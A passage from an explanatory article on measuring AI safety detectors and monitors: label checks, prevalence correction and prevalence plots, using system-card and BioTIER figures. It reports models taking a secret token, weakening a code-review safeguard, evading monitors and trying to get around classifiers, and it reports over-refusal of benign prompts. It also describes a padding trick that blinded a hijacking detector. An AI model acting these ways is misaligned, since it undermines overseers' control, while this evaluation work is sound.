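An evaluator can reduce this problem fairly easily by having people read every "harmless" run that raised an alarm, which in this example means reading 90 runs instead of 10,000. The results should then include how many labels the readers changed. Deceptive runs that both the original labels and the detector missed are much harder to find, so the measured detection rate may still be too high.

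Evaluators can also define the target by what the agent did. In the AgentDojo test, software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, so nobody had to judge its intentions. Zhang and colleagues similarly count a report as deceptive, whatever the agent intended, if it materially misleads the user in light of what the agent had already seen and done. A failure that the agent admits doesn't count as deceptive.

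This definition makes labelling easier but changes what the detection rate means. A probe that performs well on these labels may be good at spotting careless reports and poor at spotting deliberate lies. The researchers also fed transcripts of the Gemini agents that wrote the reports into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's internal activity rather than the agents' own. The result is evidence that a probe can recognise misleading reports from the transcript, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect an intention to deceive inside the agent.

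The labels came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged each run three times, with "uncertain" as an allowed answer. If Gemini misses subtle deception in a run, the test counts that run as honest, and the probe's detection rate covers only the deception that Gemini caught.

Google's researchers had to check their labels for a different reason. When Gemini rewrote a cyberattack request as a story, the result might have been harmless, and a detector would then have been right to let it through. The researchers therefore counted a rewritten attack as a success only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. Kramár and colleagues still suspect that labelling errors caused some of the probes' apparent mistakes.

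Some cases will remain uncertain after all these checks. Leaving them out usually makes a detector look better, because cases that are hard for the judges are likely to be hard for the detector to classify too. An evaluator should report the results without the uncertain cases, with all of them counted as dangerous, and with all of them counted as harmless. These results can differ widely. In the AgentDecept tests of GPT-6 Astra, the judge reached a decision on 405 of 477 runs and classified 7 of them (1.7%) as deceptive. Even if all 405 decisions were correct, the true share across all the runs could be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%, depending on the other 72.

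## Estimating how common dangerous cases are

To predict how many alarms will be false, an operator needs to know the detector's detection rate, its false-positive rate and the prevalence of dangerous cases. Prevalence is often the least certain of the three. When dangerous cases are rare, many or most of the detector's alarms may be false, so the number of alarms is an unreliable estimate of prevalence.

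### Population and unit

A prevalence figure only makes sense for a stated population. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day. Of these, 200,000 concern biology, and 200 of the biology conversations ask for dangerous help. A fast first filter sends 250,000 conversations, including 192 of the dangerous ones, to a slower second detector.

| Population | Conversations | Dangerous | Prevalence |
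|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000,000 | 200 | 0.002% |
| Biology conversations | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Conversations sent to the second detector | 250,000 | 192 | 0.077% |

An estimate of a detector's precision should use the prevalence of dangerous cases among the cases it scores. An analyst who combined the second detector's error rates with the prevalence in all conversations could underestimate its precision by a factor of nearly 40.

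The first filter raises the prevalence for the second detector in a predictable way:

prevalence after the filter = prevalence before × filter's detection rate / filter's flag rate

In the example, 0.002% × 96% / 2.5%, or 0.077%, of the conversations that pass the filter are dangerous. The filter also removes eight dangerous conversations, which measurements at the second stage can't find. The harmless conversations that reach the second detector are harder to classify than average, so its false-positive rate has to be measured on conversations that went through the same filter.

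The unit matters as much as the population. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives prevalence estimates from live traffic for three kinds of mental-health conversation:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

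The figures for users are three to seven times those for messages. The two figures in the second row also use different definitions, since the one for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The share of users would also be higher over a year than over a week. Someone evaluating a detector that scores single messages needs the figures in the last column.

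OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. Even if a detector caught every message with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others, half of its alarms would be false. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for false positives.

### From a flag rate to a prevalence

A flag rate is not a prevalence because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If *p* is the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

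flag rate = D × p + F × (1 − p)

The first term is the share of all cases that raise a correct alarm, and the second is the share that raise a false one. Subtracting F from both sides gives flag rate − F = (D − F) × p, so

p = (flag rate − F) / (D − F)

The detector in the first section's example had a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and it flagged 10.8% of 1,000 requests. The formula gives a prevalence of (10.8% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 1%. This matches the true prevalence, while the flag rate was almost eleven times as high.

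Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Researchers now use it to correct the verdicts of language models that judge other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation. The estimator appears as the "adjusted count method" in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models.

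When cases are rare, the false-positive rate affects a prevalence estimate far more than the detection rate does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a sample of posts and estimate each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. Missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by at most a tenth, but false positives can inflate it by any multiple if violations are rare enough. Pinterest therefore adjusts the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues correct the estimate for labelling errors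 once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The correction is also unreliable for weak detectors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the formula magnifies errors in the assumed rates when D and F are close. An error of one percentage point in F changes a low prevalence estimate by about 1.25 points when D is 90% and F is 10%, but by about 5 points when D is 30% and F is still 10%.

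### Flags in OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal traffic

OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra shows how sensitive the result can be. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another model simulated its software tools' responses. The misalignment monitor flagged 34 of these new turns (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

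OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the monitor on this traffic. The table assumes a detection rate of 80% and tries four possible values.

| False-positive rate | Expected false alarms among the 34 flags | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.078% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.066% |
| 0.05% | 27 | 0.016% |
| 0.063% | 34 | 0 |

If the monitor never flags harmless tasks, its flags would suggest that Astra seriously misbehaved in about one task in 1,300, but if it wrongly flags six in every 10,000 harmless tasks, Astra may never have seriously misbehaved. By Pinterest's rule of thumb, the correction is needed once the false-positive rate reaches about 0.006%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, OpenAI would have to run the monitor on nearly 50,000 tasks known to be harmless and get no false alarms.

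It would be much easier to have people read the 34 flagged transcripts. Their verdicts would give the precision directly, and the prevalence would follow without any estimate of the false-positive rate:

p = flag rate × precision / D

If reviewers found that 25 of the 34 flags were correct, the prevalence would be about 0.058%. OpenAI has published summaries of four of the flagged cases. In one, the user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. If the summaries are accurate, at least these four flags were correct, so the zero in the last row can't be right for this set of tasks.

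Flags at severity 4, the monitor's top level, have been useless for estimating prevalence. The monitor assigns this level when behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, every severity-4 flag outside synthetic tests has been a false positive. Neither Astra nor the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received one in the simulation.

On the same tasks, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3, so Astra had 53% fewer. False positives would make this improvement look smaller than it is. If both models had a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the estimated prevalence would fall from 0.106% for Sol to 0.016% for Astra, a drop of 85%. A lower detection rate for Astra could make the improvement look larger than it is. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor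 caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, and raised no false alarms, the prevalence would be 0.17% for Sol and 0.16% for Astra. The 53% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but the improvement is probably real, because misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces also fell, from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

All these estimates apply to final turns in OpenAI employees' coding tasks. OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety in public use. The simulation may also have affected Astra's behaviour. In 9.6% of the simulated runs, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

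Anthropic also monitors its internal use of new models, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.063% because the units differ. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce dozens in one task. If every task took 50 completions and no task had more than one bad one, 0.01% of completions would be 0.5% of tasks. The two companies also counted different kinds of behaviour, and Anthropic's monitored traffic included some evaluation transcripts. Without a detection rate, Anthropic's figure puts an upper limit only on the misbehaviour the monitor found, and the total could be higher.

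### Test sets and live traffic

Dangerous cases are far more common in test sets than in any of this traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that misbehave or obey an attacker's hidden instructions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share to see how the results would change.

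The researchers then tested detectors of their own. One had an AUC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. Half of the test runs were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms were correct. If 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or about one in thirteen. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports a similarly steep drop when GPT-4.1 was used to detect hidden intentions in other models' answers and their prevalence fell to 5%.

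A low false-alarm share on a benchmark can therefore be misleading. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, collected 4,054 alarms that two monitors raised on Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents. Only 638 of the alarms (16%) were false, and the better monitor had 213 false alarms out of 2,427 (9%).

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because so many of the benchmark's runs were unsafe. If each of the 1,400 test cases produced three runs, as the description suggests, the better monitor scored 4,200 runs. It correctly flagged 2,214 of them, so at least 53% of the runs were unsafe. At most 1,986 were safe, and the monitor flagged 213 of those, a false-positive rate of at least 11%. At that rate, if only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, about 99% of the monitor's alarms would be false even if it caught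 every unsafe run. On two other benchmarks, Yan and colleagues found that 39% to 58% of alarms were false, so this share varies widely even among test sets.

Failure rates on deliberately difficult test sets do not estimate failure rates in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 responded acceptably to 27% of one such set of mental-health conversations.

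Labelling a random sample of traffic would measure live prevalence directly, but the sample has to be very large when dangerous cases are rare. Pinterest reduces the labelling needed by sampling posts with many views or high risk scores more often, then weighting each sampled post to correct for its chance of selection. The risk score affects only a post's chance of being sampled, so changes in enforcement thresholds don't bias the estimate.

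An AI developer could do the same, but most of the uncertainty would come from conversations with low scores. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations have high scores. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find 40 dangerous ones, which implies about 200 in the high-scoring group. They also read 2,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring conversations and find none. They can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,500 of the low-scoring conversations are dangerous. The total could be anywhere from around 200 to more than 1,600. To narrow the range, reviewers would need to read many more low-scoring conversations.

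### When the rates change

The flag-rate correction assumes that D and F are the same in live traffic as in the test. F often differs, because it depends on what share of harmless cases are borderline. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its overall rate of 19.2% depends on the benchmark's mix of the two.

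Suppose an operator uses 19.2% to correct flag rates from live traffic in which 2% of runs are attacks. If all the harmless runs are ordinary, the detector flags 13.1% of the traffic, and the formula gives a prevalence of −11%. If they are all hard negatives, it flags 39.5%, and the formula gives 35%. The operator can tell that a negative prevalence is wrong, but could believe the 35%, which is more than 17 times the true figure.

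The mix of requests can also change from day to day. During a disease outbreak, many more people may ask a chatbot borderline questions about viruses, which would raise the flag rate without any increase in dangerous requests. Pinterest has seen something similar, since most of its labelling model's false positives are posts close to the limit of what the policy allows. When the measured prevalence jumps, the company relabels the same posts and has experts check those that most affect the estimate before accepting the rise as real. An AI developer could also estimate prevalence separately for borderline and ordinary traffic, using a different false-positive rate for each.

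Attackers can change the prevalence. If 100 of a million daily messages are dangerous, one person with a script that makes 10,000 attempts in a day raises the share of dangerous messages from 0.01% to 1%, while the share of dangerous users hardly changes. A monthly average would be too low for the day of the attack and too high for the other days, so operators who may face such attacks need one estimate for normal days and another for a surge.

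Attackers can also lower the detection rate, which makes attacks look rarer than they are. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text the attacker had planted in each hijacked run, the same detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. If 2% of runs were still attacks, an operator who used the old rates would estimate the prevalence at slightly below zero. The researchers did not check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent, so the result shows a weakness in the detector but not yet a working method of evasion.

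Prevalence is hardest to estimate for events that nobody has seen. If a judge with a known detection rate D flags none of *n* independent cases, the prevalence is below about 3 / (*n* × D) with 95% confidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of error made by customer-facing agents. The judge flagged nothing in one dataset, and the researchers conclude that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true prevalence. That conclusion is too strong if D is known, but the researchers couldn't calculate the limit because they had measured the share of error types that the judge caught, while its flag rate counted single turns of conversation.

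The upper limit on how common severity-4 behaviour is in the Astra simulation depends almost entirely on the assumed detection rate. The monitor flagged no such behaviour in 54,218 tasks, so the prevalence is below 0.007% if the monitor would catch 80% of cases, below 0.028% if it would catch 20%, and below 0.55% if it would catch only 1%. OpenAI can measure the detection rate only on synthetic examples, and it found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Anthropic's monitoring likewise found no case in which Opus 5 deliberately underperformed on a test or pursued a long-term deceptive strategy. Both results suggest that clumsy misbehaviour is rare, but they are weak evidence about a model that can hide what it is doing.

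### Giving a range

With so many uncertain inputs, an evaluator should report a range for the prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate that includes the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. Another method is to simulate that uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. They repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

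1. Draw a new random sample of the papers, with repeats allowed, and calculate the flag rate.
2. Draw new values for the detection rate and the false-positive rate, based on the number of labelled pairs behind each.
3. Put the three values into the correction formula.

The range covers the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole papers in the first step keeps related pairs together. An evaluator of a safety detector would draw whole users or conversations for the same reason.

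This works well when the condition is common, but it needs care when dangerous cases are rare. GPT-5.4 made 3 false positives on 94 dissimilar pairs, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, which is far too imprecise to estimate a prevalence of 0.1%. If a test produces no false positives, every simulated false-positive rate is zero and the range is too narrow. The evaluator should instead try values up to the highest rate consistent with that result, which is roughly three divided by the number of harmless cases.

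For Astra, 34 flags are compatible with a long-run flag rate between 0.043% and 0.088%, allowing only for chance. If the monitor's detection rate is between 50% and 90% and its false-positive rate is between 0 and 0.05%, the prevalence of severity-3 behaviour could be from 0 to about 0.18%. If reviewers had read the flagged transcripts and confirmed 25 of them, the range would be about 0.03% to 0.14%, or 300 to 1,400 serious cases in a million similar tasks. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from chance and the detection rate, so the next step would be to run the monitor on more tasks and test it on more examples of known misbehaviour.

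## Drawing and reading a prevalence plot

Once an evaluator has measured a detector's operating point and estimated a range for the prevalence, they can calculate the share of alarms that will be false at any prevalence in that range. A prevalence plot shows this share as a curve. The idea comes from clinical testing, where the condition is usually much more common than dangerous requests to an AI system, so the plot needs some changes to work well for rare events.

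### The clinical proposal

Lendrem and colleagues first circulated their proposal in 2018. They argue that the AUC is convenient for comparing medical tests because it doesn't depend on prevalence, but that this independence becomes a problem when a test is used in the clinic.

Lendrem and colleagues recommend looking at a range of prevalences because the true value is hard to estimate. The first estimate is often uncertain, and the prevalence among tested patients depends on how doctors select them. After adopting a test, doctors may use it on groups in which the disease is rarer, where it may be "virtually worthless". In the version published in 2019, they acknowledge that statisticians understand all this well, and present the plot as a teaching tool for the scientists and clinicians who develop tests. They also provide an Excel workbook that draws the plot.

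The plot shows two curves against prevalence, which runs from 0 to 100% on the horizontal axis. One curve shows false alarms as a percentage of positive results, and the other shows missed cases as a percentage of negative results. Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed along both curves.

The worked example is the mast cell activation test, a laboratory test for food allergy. It has an AUC of 0.99, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 92%. About 6% of people in the UK have a food allergy. Among 1,000 people, the test would identify 58 of the 60 with an allergy and wrongly flag 75 of the 940 without one, so 56% of the positive results would be false. It would miss about two people with an allergy, or 0.2% of those who tested negative.

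Lendrem and colleagues don't conclude that the test is useless. A false alarm may only lead to another test, but a patient whose allergy is missed may die. The 6% also describes the whole population, and doctors are more likely to test people who have already had a reaction to food. If half of the tested patients had the allergy, only 8% of the positive results would be false. A reader can find the 8% on the same curve, which makes the plot more useful than a single value for precision.

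### Deriving the curves

As before, let *p* be the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Every case falls into one of four groups, with these shares of the total:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | D × p | (1 − D) × p |
| **Harmless** | F × (1 − p) | (1 − F) × (1 − p) |

Bayes' rule gives each curve by dividing the errors in a column by that column's total:

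false-alarm share = F(1 − p) / [Dp + F(1 − p)]

missed-case share = (1 − D)p / [(1 − D)p + (1 − F)(1 − p)]

If no cases are dangerous, every alarm is false, so the first curve starts at 100%. If all cases are dangerous, every case without an alarm is a miss, so the second curve ends at 100%.

Dividing correct alarms by false ones gives a simpler form:

correct alarms / false alarms = (D / F) × p / (1 − p)

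Half of the alarms are false when this ratio is 1, which happens at a prevalence of F / (D + F). For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, this prevalence is 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 10%, which explains the 10-90-50 Rule. For the mast cell test, it is 7.6%.

If two detectors have different values of D / F, their false-alarm curves never cross between 0 and 100% prevalence. The detector with the higher value has the lower false-alarm share throughout, even if it misses almost all dangerous requests. For example, a detector that caught 1% of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless ones would have a lower false-alarm curve than one that caught 90% and wrongly flagged 0.1%. A plot of false alarms therefore has to include misses as well.

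### A worked plot for GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra card contains enough information for a prevalence plot, because it gives both error rates from an outside test. SecureBio ran the test with its own benchmark, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe in detail. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 biology prompts:

- 249 prompts on a narrow set of catastrophic risks, which a model should refuse for nearly everyone
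- 149 prompts on dual-use research, which a model should refuse for general users but could answer for verified scientists
- 144 benign prompts, which a model should always answer

A block by the developer's filters counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for. A response with only general information counts as a refusal, but a full answer with a warning does not.

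In this example the "detector" is the whole system, including the model's trained refusals and the separate filters. An alarm is a refusal of either kind, and a dangerous request is one that SecureBio wants refused. The system has no single threshold, but the plot needs only D and F. An evaluator can draw it in four steps:

1. Write down the operating point. Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous prompts and answered 95.3% of the benign ones, so D is 82.9% and F is 4.7%. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%, so D is 66.2% and F is 1%.
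2. Choose a series of prevalences, such as 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.
3. Calculate the precision at each one, which is one minus the false-alarm share.
4. Join the points into a curve for each model.

| Prevalence | Precision, Astra | Precision, Sol | Refusals per correct refusal, Astra | Refusals per correct refusal, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 88% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 15% | 40% | 6.6 | 2.5 |
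| 0.1% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 58 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.66% | 568 | 152 |

At a prevalence of 0.01%, a million requests would include 100 dangerous ones:

| Per million requests | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, refused | 83 | 66 |
| Dangerous, answered | 17 | 34 |
| Harmless, refused | about 47,000 | about 10,000 |
| Harmless, answered | about 953,000 | about 990,000 |

Astra would answer half as many dangerous requests as Sol but refuse almost five times as many harmless ones. Sol has the higher precision at every prevalence because its ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate (D / F) is 66, compared with 18 for Astra. A reader would therefore prefer Sol based on the precision curves alone but Astra based on the detection rates alone.

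The value of the change from Sol to Astra depends on prevalence. For each extra dangerous request it refuses, Astra also refuses about 2,200 more harmless ones than Sol at 0.01% prevalence, and about 22 more at 1%.

Some comparisons don't need an estimate of prevalence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for another language model, Beam, which refused 62.9% of the catastrophic-risk prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use prompts, or about 64.5% of the two groups together. It answered 97.2% of the benign prompts. Sol refused slightly more of the first two groups combined and answered slightly more of the benign prompts, so it would make fewer errors of both kinds at any prevalence. But these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

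### Which traffic the plot describes

The two rates hold only for traffic that resembles the benchmark, so the 47,000 false refusals are not a forecast for ChatGPT. BioTIER's benign prompts are deliberately difficult. Ten of their 24 themes, including virology, biosafety and bioweapons, are close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that mistaken refusals clustered in these themes for the two Claude models that refused the most benign prompts. A model is much less likely to refuse a student's question about photosynthesis.

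If only 5% of harmless requests resembled BioTIER's benign prompts and Astra never refused the rest, a million requests that included 100 dangerous ones would produce about 2,350 false refusals. Astra would still refuse 83 of the dangerous requests, so 3.4% of its refusals would be correct, compared with 0.18% in the first calculation.

An evaluator could get the same 3.4% by looking only at the difficult requests. This group contains about 50,000 harmless requests and all 100 dangerous ones, so its prevalence is 0.2%. At that prevalence, a false-positive rate of 4.7% gives a precision of 3.4%. The first calculation was wrong because it combined the false-positive rate for difficult requests with the prevalence for all requests. If the false-positive rate comes from a difficult test set, the horizontal axis has to show the prevalence among similarly difficult requests.

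The detection rate also depends on the benchmark's mix of topics. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, most of which answered every prompt on one theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety reasons. For each of the four models best at refusing dangerous prompts, that theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts the model answered. If many real dangerous requests concerned that theme, these four models would catch far fewer than their benchmark scores suggest.

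SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the vast amount of AI use in biology as legitimate. As with Anthropic's biology classifier, the share of refused users who intend harm is therefore probably much lower than the precision.

### Adapting the plot to rare events

The original axis runs from 0 to 100%, so all prevalences below 1% share the first hundredth of its width. A logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 10% gives each tenfold change the same space. It can't include zero, but an evaluator can note that every alarm would be false at that prevalence.

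The vertical axis has a similar problem. Astra's false-alarm share is 98.3% at a prevalence of 0.1% and 99.8% at 0.01%. These points would almost touch at the top of an ordinary plot, although one refusal in 58 is correct at the first prevalence and only one in 568 at the second. Plotting precision on a logarithmic scale separates them. When dangerous cases are rare and most alarms are false, precision is roughly (D / F) × p, so each curve becomes nearly a straight line. The lines for Astra and Sol are then parallel, and Sol's precision is about 3.7 times Astra's.

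The original missed-case curve is almost useless at low prevalence, because even a system that refuses nothing looks excellent on it. At 0.01% prevalence, about 0.002% of the requests that Astra answers would be dangerous, but the figure for a system that refused nothing would still be only 0.01%. An evaluator should instead plot missed cases per million requests and print the share of dangerous requests that the system misses, which is 17.1% for Astra.

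Counts are also useful for describing false alarms. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* reviews evidence that patients and health professionals understand counts of people better than conditional percentages. One of its examples is a score for predicting serious harm in patients who arrive at an emergency department after fainting. The score has an AUC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 56%. Of 1,000 such patients, about 36 will suffer serious harm. The score puts 460 of the 1,000 in the "at risk" group, including about 33 of those 36.

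That paper recommends drawing 1,000 circles and colouring them by outcome. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 1,000 circles would usually include no dangerous requests, so AI evaluators need counts per million requests, or per day if reviewers have to handle the alarms.

Counts also show that the number of false alarms barely changes with prevalence when prevalence is low. If prevalence rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, Astra's correct refusals rise from 83 to 829 per million, but its false refusals stay at about 47,000. An operator who knows the false-positive rate on live traffic can therefore plan for the false alarms without knowing the prevalence, but needs the prevalence to judge whether the correct alarms justify them.

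Lendrem and colleagues mark the estimated prevalence with a single vertical line at 6%. For dangerous requests, a shaded range is better, because estimates of their prevalence are often uncertain by a factor of several or more. If the range runs from 0.01% to 0.1%, a reader can see that Astra's precision on benchmark-like traffic would be between about 0.2% and 2%.

The curves also need uncertainty bands. SecureBio normally runs each BioTIER prompt ten times, but if only the 144 different benign prompts count as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.3% to 9.5% for Astra's false-positive rate and 0.2% to 4.3% for Sol's. At those rates, a million benign requests like the benchmark's would lead to about 23,000 to 95,000 false refusals from Astra and 2,000 to 43,000 from Sol.

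A simple way to draw a band for precision is to combine the lowest plausible detection rate with the highest plausible false-positive rate for the lower end, and the reverse for the upper end. At a prevalence of 1%, this gives 8% to 28% for Astra and 13% to 76% for Sol. These bands are somewhat too wide, because both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Overlapping bands don't show that the two models perform equally well. SecureBio could estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the models' responses prompt by prompt.

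If the operator can still choose the threshold, the plot should have one curve for each candidate. The published figures for Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe are enough to draw three:

| Threshold set for a false-positive rate of | Detection rate | Precision at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.8% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 47% | 8.2% | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 72% | 20% | 2.5% |

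The strictest threshold has the best precision at every prevalence shown but by far the lowest detection rate. A reader can probably follow no more than three or four curves, especially if each has an uncertainty band.

### What the plot leaves out

A prevalence plot shows how many errors of each kind to expect but not how much they matter. A blocked homework question and a blocked vaccine project each count as one false alarm, and the plot doesn't show how many of either would be acceptable in exchange for one more correct refusal.

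The curves also assume that D and F stay the same as prevalence changes, which is often wrong in practice. A topic filter placed before a detector, for example, usually raises both the prevalence and the detector's false-positive rate, so reading further right along the old curve overstates the gain in precision. Doctors have the same problem when they test only patients with symptoms, because many of those without the disease have a similar condition. In both cases, the evaluator has to draw a new curve.

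SecureBio's prompts were single messages, and Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or prompts in several languages. Astra's 82.9% detection rate therefore applies to people who ask directly. If attackers reduced the rate to 20%, a million benchmark-like requests, 100 of them dangerous, would still produce about 47,000 false refusals but only 20 correct ones. An evaluator who has tested a detector against attacks can add a second curve with the lower detection rate.

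A correct refusal also may not prevent harm, because the user can try another model. The most permissive model in the BioTIER study, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. But an answer may be harmless, since the benchmark doesn't measure whether the information in it is accurate or useful.

A prevalence plot can become outdated quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts it didn't answer, fell from 62.7% on October 29 to 43.3% a week later, while the model still refused nearly all of the dangerous prompts. Grok 4.7's detection rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. SecureBio attributes both changes to the developers' filters, so even readers who know the exact model version can't assume that an old curve still applies.

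The safeguards in use matter as much as the date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the successor to GPT-6 Astra would help users evade the screening of DNA orders. An early variant without the biology filters refused only 2.1% of requests, while the variants with full safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI later supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the filters.

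### Precision contours and the "prevalence threshold"

A prevalence plot fixes the threshold and varies the prevalence. Thomas, Kenny and colleagues (2017), in *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves*, do the reverse. They fix the prevalence and draw a line on the ROC plot through all the operating points with the same precision. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the line:

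D = F × (1 − p) / p × precision / (1 − precision)

This is a straight line from the lower left corner of the plot. Any operating point above it has higher precision than the target. If the detector's ROC curve never rises above the line, no threshold can reach the target.

Thomas and colleagues developed the method for a test to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that affects about 5% of first-time mothers. They wanted a positive result to mean a risk of at least 1 in 7.5, about the same as for a woman who had the condition in an earlier pregnancy. At 5% prevalence, a test that catches half the cases meets this target if its false-positive rate is no more than 17%. They also wanted a negative result to mean a risk of no more than about 1 in 90. They concluded that a single test was unlikely to meet both targets, and suggested developing separate tests to identify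 women at high risk and women at low risk.

When dangerous prompts are rarer, the false-positive rate has to be much lower. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and an operator wants at least one alarm in ten to be correct, the detection rate has to be at least 111 times the false-positive rate. For the sleeper-agent probe, the ratio is 19 at the first threshold in the table above, 90 at the second and 256 at the third, so only the third and strictest threshold meets the target. The contour for this target is so close to the left edge of an ordinary ROC plot that the false-positive axis has to be logarithmic to make it readable.

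Precision contours are better when a developer is choosing a threshold and knows the prevalence fairly well. A prevalence plot is better for a reader who is judging a detector at a threshold someone else chose and doesn't know how common dangerous cases are. A thorough evaluation could include both, since they can be drawn from the same data.

Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, proposes a way to mark a critical point on the curve of precision against prevalence. This "prevalence threshold" is unrelated to a detector's alarm threshold. It is the prevalence at which the curve bends most sharply:

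prevalence threshold = √F / (√D + √F)

Balayla describes the bend as the point below which classification systems "start to fail". It falls at a prevalence of 19% for Astra on BioTIER and 11% for Sol. But Astra's precision at that point is still 81%, so "fail" is too strong a word. The bend also depends on how the axes are drawn, and it moves or disappears when the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

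More seriously, the formula ignores how much harm each kind of error does. For the mammography results in the first section, the prevalence threshold is about 16%, while only 0.6% of the women had cancer. The screening would fail this standard by a wide margin, yet a health service may reasonably accept six false alarms for each cancer it finds. A detector with Astra's detection rate would need a false-positive rate below one in a million to have a prevalence threshold as low as 0.1%. Almost every detector of rare dangerous requests would fail too, including good ones, so evaluators should leave this marker off the plot.

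### A caption for the plot

Readers often see a plot without the text around it, so its caption has to identify the system, the safeguards that were active, the test date and the test cases. It should also state the operating point, the source of the prevalence range and the kind of traffic that the curves describe. For GPT-6 Astra, a report could print the following:

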